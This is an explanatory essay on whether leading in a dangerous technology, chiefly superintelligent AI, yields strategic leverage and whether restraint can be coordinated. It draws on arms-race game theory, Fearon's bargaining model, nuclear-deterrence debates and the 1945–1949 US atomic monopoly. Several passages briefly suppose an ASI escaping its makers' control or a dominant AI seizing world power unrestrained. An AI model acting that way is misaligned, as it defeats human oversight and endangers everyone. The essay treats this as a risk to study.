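# The strategic advantage of leading in a dangerous technology, and whether it can be coordinated away

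## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The strategic advantage of leading in a dangerous technology is the power that a state or company may gain over others by being the first to have a technology that can do great harm. The idea comes from the study of arms races, and its main precedent is the atomic bomb, which the United States had for four years before any other country did. Writers have since applied the idea to biological weapons, molecular manufacturing and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The prospect of such an advantage draws rivals into a race. It also threatens any plan to delay a technology until there is some protection against it, because a party that goes ahead anyway may gain the advantage the others gave up.

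A *lead* is how long one developer has a working technology before its nearest rival does. *Leverage* is the ability to get concessions from others because of what one could do to them or withhold from them. Leverage depends on the technology as well as the length of the lead. A country might be ten years ahead in something that nobody fears or needs and gain no leverage, while a lead of a few months in a weapon could give it a great deal. Any lead can shrink through *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from its first developer to others by research, purchase, copying or espionage.

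The argument has five steps:

1. The first party to develop a powerful and harmful technology gains leverage over everyone who lacks it.
2. So no rival wants to come second.
3. All the rivals might still prefer that protection against the technology arrive before the technology itself.
4. But whoever breaks that order, and develops the dangerous technology while the others wait, gains the leverage.
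5. So restraint is unstable.

### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the argument concerned nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. A state with assemblers could produce weapons faster than any rival could respond, which is an extreme form of step 1. Drexler doubted that suppression would work, because a country that banned the research at home would restrain only itself, and a worldwide ban would need more inspection than states were likely to accept. He put more hope in the party ahead in the technology, which he called the leading force, using its lead to get defences in place.

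Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite lesson. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) named robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as threats to the human species and called for "relinquishment", or giving up certain lines of research altogether. Within months, the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the most one could ask for. "Inevitable" is stronger than "unstable", but the two men were arguing over step 5, which concerns whether a general decision to stop could hold.

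The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a position between them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he thought a watertight ban on a commercially attractive technology was close to impossible in a world of many independent powers. He thought the order in which technologies arrive was easier to influence, and he called the attempt to get protective technologies before dangerous ones *differential technological development*. Step 3 gets its modern form from this idea. It is less demanding than Joy's proposal, but it still requires the party that could be first to wait, so step 4 is a problem for it just as it is for relinquishment. In later work, Bostrom also named the limiting case of step 1 a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

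### The argument as policy

Steps 1 and 2 are now close to official American doctrine on AI. President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins SI, whoever wins super intelligence, wins". He also claimed a large lead over China and promised to "encourage" the technology, "not rein it in". The conservative site RedState quotes the passage in *Trump: Globalists Will Never Control 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

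"Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI in general, including programs that just draft e-mails. An executive order of 29 September made the term mandatory across the executive branch, according to Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'*. It is easily confused with *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), which in the research literature means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant fields.

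By November the position was harder to read. On the 19th Euronews (2026) ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*. The next day, back from meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described one agreement, that humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks included it.

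Bessent added that this agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. According to The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. If he is right, the lead itself already provides protection.

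Others in Washington want to wait. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban ASI, according to VOA. Anyone defending her proposal has to answer steps 4 and 5 of the argument.

### Who disputes which step

The case against step 1 is that most technologies have never worked this way. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of Thomas Edison, who may have won the "race" for electricity. He got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. The essay limits this comparison to the case where AI is "only" a normal transformative technology, like cars or computers, so someone who expects ASI can accept all of it and still believe step 1. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) assumes that ASI would give a decisive military advantage. The disagreement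 over step 1 is therefore mostly about what kind of technology AI will become.

Step 2 depends on how much better it is to come first than second, which formal models of races call the *winner's advantage*, or W. At W = 0 the order of finishing makes no difference, and at W = 1 the winner takes everything. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, objects that a large W does not settle whether racing is wise. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a purely selfish competitor. The title compares such a competitor to the Trojans, who were keen to bring in the horse that led to their city's fall.

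The preference in step 3 can fail, even though hardly anyone is against having a *protective technology*, one that lowers the harm a dangerous technology can do, as a vaccine or a software repair does. Waiting for one has drawbacks, and the people who bear them may not think the protection is worth the delay. A reader's comment under the LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of a leader who believes that ASI would cure ageing, and who may therefore see delay as a personal death sentence. The essay itself describes a more general case. If the danger seems very small, and the gain from winning seems larger than the loss from losing, both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause, so they share no wish for restraint that either could betray. Game theorists call this a deadlock.

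Step 4 covers two kinds of party. A *defector* develops the dangerous technology after agreeing, or being expected, to hold back. A *non-participant* never joined the restraint, so it breaks no promise by going ahead. Either may take the lead that others gave up, but an agreement's penalties apply only to parties that signed it. Grace's objection is stronger here, because the party that goes ahead alone also faces the danger first, and a government that loses control of its own system gains no leverage over anybody. Katzke and Futerman list loss of control over the ASI as one of three risks that a race to ASI would heighten, along with war between great powers and the undermining of liberal democracy.

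### Two games behind step 5

Calling restraint "unstable" can mean either that each party would break it even if it trusted the others to keep it, or that each would break it only for fear that the others will. Most of the dispute over step 5 is about which of these is true. Two small games show the difference exactly.

Two states, A and B, each choose once between restraint and racing. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the first number in each cell is A's. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither state can do better by changing only its own choice.

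The *prisoner's dilemma* has these payoffs:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both restrained. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and trust doesn't change this, because A would still do better by racing even if it were certain that B would keep a promise to restrain.

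Now let the 3 and the 4 change places, so that each side likes mutual restraint better than a lead of its own. The result is a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a rabbit each:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A now gets 4 by restraining and only 3 by racing, so A restrains too. The same holds for B, which makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium as well, because a state that expects its rival to race gets 2 by racing and only 1 by restraining. Each side's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

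If the payoffs are treated as amounts rather than rankings, and p is the probability A assigns to B restraining, A's average payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p) from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Restraint is better when p is above one half. If lone restraint is a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 1, A needs to be more than seven-eighths sure that B will restrain. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium then, but a nervous government will have trouble reaching it.

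One technology can produce both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a nuclear example in which building the bomb costs 1 and a state that has it alone can take 2 from its rival. Building is then a prisoner's dilemma. Launching is a trust dilemma once both sides can strike back, because neither wants to attack a rival that holds its fire, but each would rather strike first than second if it thinks an attack is coming.

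For AI, the same essay makes the choice of game depend on q, the probability that an ASI, once built, escapes its makers' control and ruins everyone. Let V be the value of winning and D the size of the loss in a disaster, and let mutual restraint count as 0. A state that races alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q)V − qD, so restraint is better when q is greater than V/(V + D). This threshold is 50 per cent if D equals V, 10 per cent if D is nine times V, and 1 per cent if D is ninety-nine times V. The race is a prisoner's dilemma (or a deadlock) when q is below the threshold and a trust dilemma when q is above it.

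The essay responds to people such as Hunter Ash, whose tweet on the AI race it quotes: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Ash relies on the horror of losing, but the threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be. This is a little less reassuring than it sounds, because a worse loss raises the confidence each side needs in the other, as the −5 above did. The threshold also applies to the q each leader believes in, and one leader below it is enough to end the arrangement, since the other side will see this and race too. VOA reports that Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November. A leader who means that literally may well be playing the first game while his counterpart plays the second.

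Katzke and Futerman also call the race to ASI a trust dilemma. They think this follows from the racers' own premises, because if ASI is as powerful as the case for racing assumes, the race is too dangerous to want. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the American research organisation RAND, uses the opposite label.

The label matters because the two games call for different remedies. In a trust dilemma, the parties need assurance, which comes mostly from *verification*, or checking by inspection or technical means that parties keep an agreement. Its value depends on *breakout time*, the time a party needs to get from permitted activity to the forbidden capability. Annual inspections are of little use against a rival that can break out in a month. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone must both detect a breach and make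 the violator lose more from it than the lead is worth, whether through a penalty or, in the extreme case, through *preventive force*, an attack or sabotage meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability it does not yet have.

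## How a technological lead becomes leverage over other states

The only state with a dangerous technology can turn its lead into power in three ways. It can threaten to use the technology, or to withhold it, unless others give it what it wants. It can disarm a rival by force before the rival catches up. Or it can write the rules for everyone, such as who may own the technology and who inspects whom, while no other state is strong enough to refuse.

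A powerful technology is not enough for any of these. The leader must also be the only one who has it, own enough working units, convince others that it would use them, and face no effective countermeasure. What these conditions amount to depends on the route:

| | Threatening | Disarming a rival | Setting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exclusivity** | The target cannot answer in kind or get the same thing elsewhere | Lasts until the attack is over | Lasts until the rules are in force |
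| **Enough usable units** | Enough to carry out the threat | Enough to hit every site that matters | Enough to enforce the rules on several states at once |
| **Credible will** | The target believes the leader would bear the cost of acting | The leader really does attack | Others believe the leader would punish a breach and keep its own promises |
| **No countermeasure** | No defence, shelter or counter-threat | No hiding, dispersal or quick rebuilding | No secret programme that escapes inspection |

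The leverage a state gains from a technology also depends on how many units it has built, which is easy to overlook. A prototype poses little threat, and a state with three bombs cannot disarm a rival with thirty airfields. The same applies to AI, because copying a system is cheap but building the drones or missiles it designs is expensive.

### What a lead is worth in a bargain

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states ever fight, given that war harms both sides and they could avoid the harm by agreeing on the outcome beforehand. His model also shows what a technological lead is worth.

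Two states, A and B, have to divide something worth 100. Either can refuse and go to war, in which case the winner takes everything and each side loses 10 by fighting. If A wins with probability p, war is worth 100p − 10 to A on average, so A will accept nothing less. War is worth 100(1 − p) − 10 to B on average, so B will let A have up to 100p + 10. Any split that gives A between 100p − 10 and 100p + 10 is better for both than fighting.

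Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, but each side would lose 10 by fighting. If they are evenly matched (p = 0.5), both prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60 to war. Say they have settled on 50. A then acquires a new weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.9, and the range moves to between 80 and 100. A would now rather fight than keep accepting 50. B would expect to gain nothing from a war, because its one-in-ten chance of winning is worth 10 and it would lose 10 by fighting. B therefore does better to hand over at least another 30, so A benefits from its lead without fighting.

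Now suppose that A would lose 60 instead of 10 by using the weapon, because of retaliation, fallout, lost allies or horror at home. War with the weapon is then worth only 90 − 60 = 30 to A, less than the 40 it could insist on before. A could still leave the weapon in storage and fight the old kind of war, so its minimum stays at 40. Even if the weapon made victory certain, using it would be worth only 40. B might still give way out of fear, since the top of the range is still 100. But A can no longer insist on more than the old split of 50, because it prefers that split to using the weapon, and B can work this out. A's leverage therefore depends more on whether it can credibly threaten to use the weapon than on how powerful the weapon is.

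As Fearon points out, the costs in the model are relative to the stakes. If A cared ten times as much about the thing in dispute, the same damage would count as 6 instead of 60, and A's minimum would rise to 84. The same arsenal can therefore give a state substantial leverage over a matter of national survival and none over a tariff.

B also has to believe that A has the weapon. If A knows that its chance of winning is 0.9 while B thinks it is 0.5, A will accept no less than 80 and B will offer no more than 60. They may then fight a war that both would have avoided if they had agreed on the odds. A can't convince B just by telling the truth, because a state without the weapon would have the same reason to claim it had one. This gap between what a state knows and what it can credibly say is one of Fearon's two main explanations for war between rational states.

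A demonstration would settle the matter, but it would also show B what it must defend against. This is a much more serious drawback for a secret way into B's military networks than for a bomb, because B will close the way in as soon as it learns of it. Some of the capabilities best suited to disarming a rival are therefore hard to use as threats.

### Using a lead before it ends

Fearon's other explanation is that states cannot bind themselves to future promises, and it bears directly on the second route. Suppose A and B divide the same 100 every year for ten years, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it for the remaining years. A's chance of winning is 0.9 this year, but B will have the weapon next year, which will permanently return A's chance to 0.5.

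If A attacks now, it can expect 0.9 × 1,000 − 10 = 890. If it waits, B can offer it at most the whole 100 this year. After that, the threat of war over the nine remaining years is worth 0.5 × 900 − 10 = 440 to A, and B has no need to concede more. Waiting therefore brings A at most 540. B would promise to be generous later if A held off, but nobody could enforce that promise once B was strong. In Fearon's account, a declining state can have reason to attack even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept.

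In this example, A's own loss from attacking would have to exceed 800 before waiting became the better choice. A loss of 60, which undermined the threat in the one-year case, makes little difference when A stands to gain a decade of dominance. But this assumes the attack stops B permanently. If bombing sets B back by only a year or two, A gets better terms for that long and then faces the same decision again, and by then B will have learned to hide its laboratories.

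The same calculation can also give a state that expects to fall behind a reason to attack first. If B expects A to pull ahead next year, and both now have an even chance of winning, B can expect 490 from attacking at once and no more than 180 from waiting. So B may attack before A's technology is ready to protect it.

Rules that reflect a state's lead can similarly break down as that lead shrinks. A division that gives A 80 and B 20 is acceptable to B while A's chance of winning a war is 0.9. Once B has caught up, it can expect 40 from a war, so it will want to break the agreement. An agreement that will last after B catches up can give A no more than 60. The leader must therefore choose between terms that reflect its current lead and terms that will last, unless the rules prevent anyone from catching up.

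The American Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed international control of atomic energy. In *Superintelligent takeover*, Ben Walker imagines a digital version of the plan, in which a dominant nation persuades the others to give up their own AI in the name of global unity. The other nations would then have to trust the one state that still had AI.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A leader with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage no longer needs to bargain. In Fearon's model, the leader, A, would have a chance of winning close to 1 and losses from fighting close to 0, so it would have no reason to accept a split that didn't give it close to 100. To hold such an advantage, the leader would need to meet all four conditions at once, against everyone else.

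In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought that whether the leader in AI would get this far depended mainly on how quickly AI improved. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the first project would probably finish that transition before a second had properly begun. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

He also asked whether the leader would use such an advantage to create a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. In Walker's summary of the argument, human considerations kept the United States from doing this with its nuclear lead in the 1940s, and a dominant AI system might face few such barriers. This affects the credible will in the table above. Fearon's A has a cost of 60 partly because people recoil from using certain weapons, and an AI acting on its own might not.

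Govind Pimpale observes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that much thinking about AI policy now takes the possibility of a decisive advantage for granted. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the strongest claims. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He thinks a state that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it with strength elsewhere. Superintelligence is different, in his view, because it would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers who could work on every kind of weapon.

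In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND sorts the capabilities that such advocates expect into four groups. The first is offensive military and cyber power that other states could not defend against. The second is a defence good enough to stop a large nuclear attack. The third is economic growth fast enough to change the distribution of power, and the fourth is tools for manipulating information that could "reprogram" an adversary's political system.

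Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage would require three conditions. The leap in capability must be sudden, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one. ASI must be able to undermine nuclear deterrents, and rivals must fail to interfere while the project is under way. Announcing the plan in advance makes the third condition harder to meet. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that a state facing a rival's imminent monopoly would threaten to sabotage the rival's data centres.

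*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that the first developer would obtain the advantage at all. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. One reason for doubt is that perhaps no single step in AI progress is decisive. On a scale of numbered levels, a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Coming first would then be worth little without a long lead. People who favour racing seem to imagine instead a level that dominates every level below it, even the one just before.

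They think such a lead would be hard to get. Catching up may be cheaper than pushing ahead, and rivals can steal the model or sabotage the project. If each AI system quickly built a better one, a wide gap might open anyway. But the leading state would also be more likely to lose control of its system, in which case no state would have the advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that their arguments are inconclusive, and they lower the value of racing alone only "modestly". In their payoff table, which begins as a prisoner's dilemma, that value falls from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, so racing is no longer better than restraint when the rival holds back. But only the ranking of the payoffs counts, so a modest reduction matters only if a lead was barely preferable to mutual restraint in the first place. A government that expects to rule the world at level 30 can accept their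 doubts and still rank winning first.

Their argument about levels also assumes that close competitors stay close. The AI Impacts essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, disputes this even when progress is gradual, because a lead of a few months is a bigger advantage when everyone is moving faster.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

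The argument over nuclear weapons is more concrete, because people know roughly what an attacker would have to do. A nuclear-armed state is very hard to conquer as long as it has a *second-strike capability*, meaning enough of its weapons would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. In the bargaining model, this makes A's cost enormous however likely A is to win.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to defeat a nuclear retaliatory force. An attacker could destroy the entire arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the systems leaders would use to order retaliation. Or it could shoot down whatever the victim managed to launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI probably won't enable an attacker to defeat such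 a force.

Fearon agrees. Thirty years after his bargaining model, he contributed a chapter to the same collection as Mueller, in which he uses "AGI" to cover superintelligence too. He goes through all three methods:

- **A first strike** has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same moment. That takes thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole thing, so no AI could give its government a reliable estimate of the odds. The defender can add decoys or choose hiding places by tossing a coin. If AI made the oceans transparent, a colleague suggested to Fearon, submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.
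- **An attack on command systems** would work only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender can also cut these systems off from outside networks more rigorously.
- **Missile defence** is no help against weapons that don't arrive by missile. A state could smuggle small bombs into its adversary's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

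Fearon uses North Korea to show that greater wealth and a larger arsenal give a state little advantage against a working deterrent. The United States has a vastly larger economy and thousands more warheads, but it cannot safely invade and has had no noticeable success in coercing the Kim government to stop its nuclear programme. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent, so an AI lead would bring limited leverage over any state with a secure deterrent.

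His argument has two limits. First, he grants that an AI able to brainwash a country's commanders would defeat all of these defences, although he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems by then. Second, the argument applies only to states with nuclear weapons. An AI lead could give its holder a great deal of leverage over the more than 180 countries that have none, unless a nuclear ally is willing to run risks for them.

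AI could also weaken deterrence without defeating it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Lt. Gen. John Shanahan warns that a system that reliably located missile submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect that AI could encourage arms races, riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times, according to the summary of their interview. These effects would be bad for the leader too and would not give it leverage over other states.

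### Several breakthroughs at once

Fearon's replies mostly deal with one capability at a time, but a lead in research speed might produce several at once. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that a large AI lead could undo the deterrence that has limited great-power conflict since the late 1950s. His essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes how AI-assisted research might do this by giving the leader more precise missiles, ways to find submarines and mobile launchers, and defences against retaliation.

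These capabilities reinforce one another. Precise missiles kill fewer bystanders, which makes a first strike politically easier for A's government to order. The strike also doesn't have to destroy every enemy weapon, because missile defence can intercept some of those launched in retaliation.

An attacker with several independent ways of stopping warheads can tolerate more failures in each. Suppose the defender has 200 warheads, and the attacker wants a 90 per cent chance that none reaches its target. A single method would have to stop each warhead 99.95 per cent of the time. With two methods that fail independently, such as a first strike and then missile defence, each would need to work about 98 per cent of the time. With a third independent method, the figure falls to about 92 per cent. That is still extremely demanding, but engineers might hope to reach it.

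The weak point is the assumption that the first strike and missile defence would fail independently. A bomb already hidden in a city would escape both if the attacker didn't know about it, and it could destroy that city even if the attacker stopped the other 200 warheads. The attacker would also be relying on success rates that it had never been able to test together against a real enemy.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear deterrents only delay the leader. A state can use that time to make its retaliation more secure, but without a comparable AI base it will not do so fast enough, and the leader will eventually disempower it. Fearon's chapter partly answers this. An idea for a weapon has to pass through factories, training and thousands of organisational decisions before it becomes a military capability, and faster research doesn't remove these delays. The attacker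 must build and deploy its systems on a huge scale, while the defender only has to keep a few weapons safe. This seems to favour the defender, provided it knows it needs to act.

A state may not know how advanced a rival's AI is. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* criticises the common assumption that great powers will see their rivals' progress in AI, and so recognise the critical threshold before anyone crosses it. Overestimating a rival's AI is dangerous too. Mueller's chapter argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what it can do, so a government might attack a rival's AI programme to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible.

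In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare for this uncertainty instead of betting on coming first. It would do so by making its AI industry more resilient and developing counters to the military capabilities that AI might give an adversary. The plan addresses the last condition in the table, the absence of a countermeasure, and would be useful whoever was ahead.

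## What the nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 gave the United States

The four years after August 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs, are the best available test of the claim that a lead brings leverage. Some American leaders expected a great deal from the bomb. Harry Truman wrote in his memoirs that James Byrnes, soon to be his secretary of state, told him in the spring of 1945 that the bomb might let the United States dictate terms at the end of the war.

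The atomic bomb arguably made Japan surrender. The Japanese government did so within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week, and historians still argue over which mattered more. Influencing the Soviet Union, a victorious power with a huge army in the middle of Europe, was a harder test of the bomb's power.

### A few dozen bombs

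The American arsenal was tiny for most of the four years. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official count. Scott Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard collection of American historical statistics, gives a higher one.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Total yield in megatons | Bombs, higher count |
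|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. By 1960 the official total yield of the US nuclear stockpile had reached 20,491 megatons, almost five thousand times the 1949 figure.

The United States had a large arsenal for only the last few months of its four-year nuclear monopoly. The early bombs were close to laboratory products, and a trained team needed about two days to assemble one. Tests in the spring of 1948 proved a design that got 75 per cent more yield from the same amount of fissile material. Mass production began only in March 1949, five months before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

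Aircraft and crews were also scarce. In 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty B-29 bombers modified to carry an atomic bomb, all of them in one unit in New Mexico. When General Curtis LeMay took over the Strategic Air Command that autumn, he doubted that his crews could find their targets. In January 1949 he ordered all of them to make a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio. By his own account, no aircraft completed the mission as planned.

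Hardly anyone knew how small the arsenal was. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and "a few others" could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes the speech.

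This secrecy was useful in bargaining, since a government with thirteen bombs would want its rival to think it had many more. But it also kept information from American planners. The intelligence officers who estimated what the Soviet army could do in a war didn't know the timing or scale of American atomic attacks, so they left out the effect of those attacks.

### What an atomic attack would have done

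In October 1948, with the Soviet Union blockading Berlin, the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to judge what their planned atomic offensive would achieve. A committee of six officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force replied in May 1949 with *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), which assessed the opening phase of a war plan called TROJAN. In that phase, bombers would attack 70 urban areas in about thirty days, mainly with atomic bombs. By the official count, the United States didn't have enough bombs in 1948 to hit each area once.

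The committee assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target, because other officers were studying the chances of delivery. Even on this generous assumption, it did not expect the attack to win the war. It estimated that Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 per cent, though some of the loss could be repaired. Up to 2.7 million people would die, and another 4 million would be casualties. The Soviet Union had won the war against Germany despite losing roughly ten times as many people.

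Harmon and his colleagues thought most Soviet people would take the bombing as proof of what their government had told them about foreign powers, and would fight harder. They thought Soviet forces could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though shortages, above all of fuel, would weaken them later.

Even without a bomb, the Soviet Union could therefore threaten to respond to the destruction of its cities by occupying the countries that the United States most wanted to protect. In terms of Fearon's bargaining model, the bomb raised America's chance of winning a war, but to nowhere near 1, and the cost of fighting stayed very high.

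The committee still called the bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort. It described the advantages of early use as "transcending" and wanted the country to be ready to deliver as many bombs as possible. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed. In a draft memorandum attached to the report, they added that the figure from Harmon and colleagues was an average for all industry and that oil refining would suffer much more. They treated the passages on Soviet morale as informed opinion.

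### What Washington wanted and what it got

The most important American demand in 1945 concerned Eastern Europe. At Yalta that February, Stalin had agreed to free elections in the countries his army was occupying. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and Byrnes joked back that he would pull it out if Molotov did not stop stalling.

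The conference ended without agreement. In December Byrnes settled for adding two outside politicians to each of the governments of Romania and Bulgaria, which left the communists in control. By the spring of 1948, communist parties also ran Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

Molotov's jokes fit the Soviet policy of showing no fear of the bomb, since any sign of fear would have invited more demands. Stalin told a British journalist in September 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but couldn't decide a war. In November 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, Molotov announced that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to exist. Stalin was in fact worried enough to put enormous resources into a bomb of his own. But he seems to have judged, probably correctly, that the United States would not start an atomic war over who governed Romania.

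Berlin was the most direct contest of the period. On 24 June 1948, the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals into the western part of the city, hoping to stop the Western powers from founding a West German state or to push them out of Berlin. The American monopoly had not deterred the blockade. In July Truman sent about sixty B-29s to Britain. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, and newspapers described the new arrivals as atomic bombers. But none of them was equipped to carry an atomic bomb, and the bombs stayed in the United States in civilian hands.

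The blockade went on for another ten months, until Stalin lifted it on 12 May 1949. It failed mainly because American and British aircraft kept the city supplied, while a Western counter-blockade hurt industry in the Soviet zone. The bombers may have had some effect, because Soviet fighters harassed the transport planes but never set out to shoot them down. But shooting them down would have risked war with the United States even without the bomb, and it is hard to say how much the bomb added to that risk.

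Two earlier crises ended better for Washington. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past their promised withdrawal date in March 1946, but left in May. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one, and Iran had meanwhile offered Moscow an oil concession. That August the Soviet Union demanded a share in the defence of the Turkish Straits. It dropped the demand after the United States backed Turkey and sent warships to the Mediterranean.

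American success in these years depended largely on what the United States wanted. The economist Thomas Schelling later distinguished *deterrence*, a threat meant to stop someone from acting, from *compellence*, a threat meant to make someone do something, such as give up territory. The United States had some success in resisting new Soviet demands, but almost none in getting Stalin to give up what he already held. People who say that a lead brings leverage usually mean the second kind of success.

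### Why the United States did not attack

In Fearon's model, a declining leader has a reason to attack while it is still ahead, and several people at the time made this argument for attacking the Soviet Union.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner for nuclear disarmament, argued for several years after 1945 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. He expected the Soviet government to give way. If it didn't, he preferred a war while only the West had the bomb to a later war in which both sides had it.

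John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the bomb and helped found game theory, saw no need for an ultimatum. He believed that war with the Soviet Union was coming anyway and that every delay therefore helped the enemy. *Life* magazine attributed to him a 1950 remark that anyone who wanted to bomb the Soviets tomorrow should ask why not today.

But attacking while ahead makes sense only if the leader would probably win. In the previous section's ten-year example, the leader's chance of a lasting victory, p, must be above 55 per cent, because attacking is worth 1,000p − 10 and waiting is worth 540. Von Neumann's argument depended on the bomb being able to end the war, and Harmon's committee had found that the planned offensive would not end it. The United States could have kept bombing, but the Red Army would have held Paris in the meantime.

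In April 1950, after the monopoly had ended, a strategy paper for Truman called NSC-68 formally rejected preventive war. It argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that responsibility for one would be morally corrosive. It also argued that bombing alone would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia. That September the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

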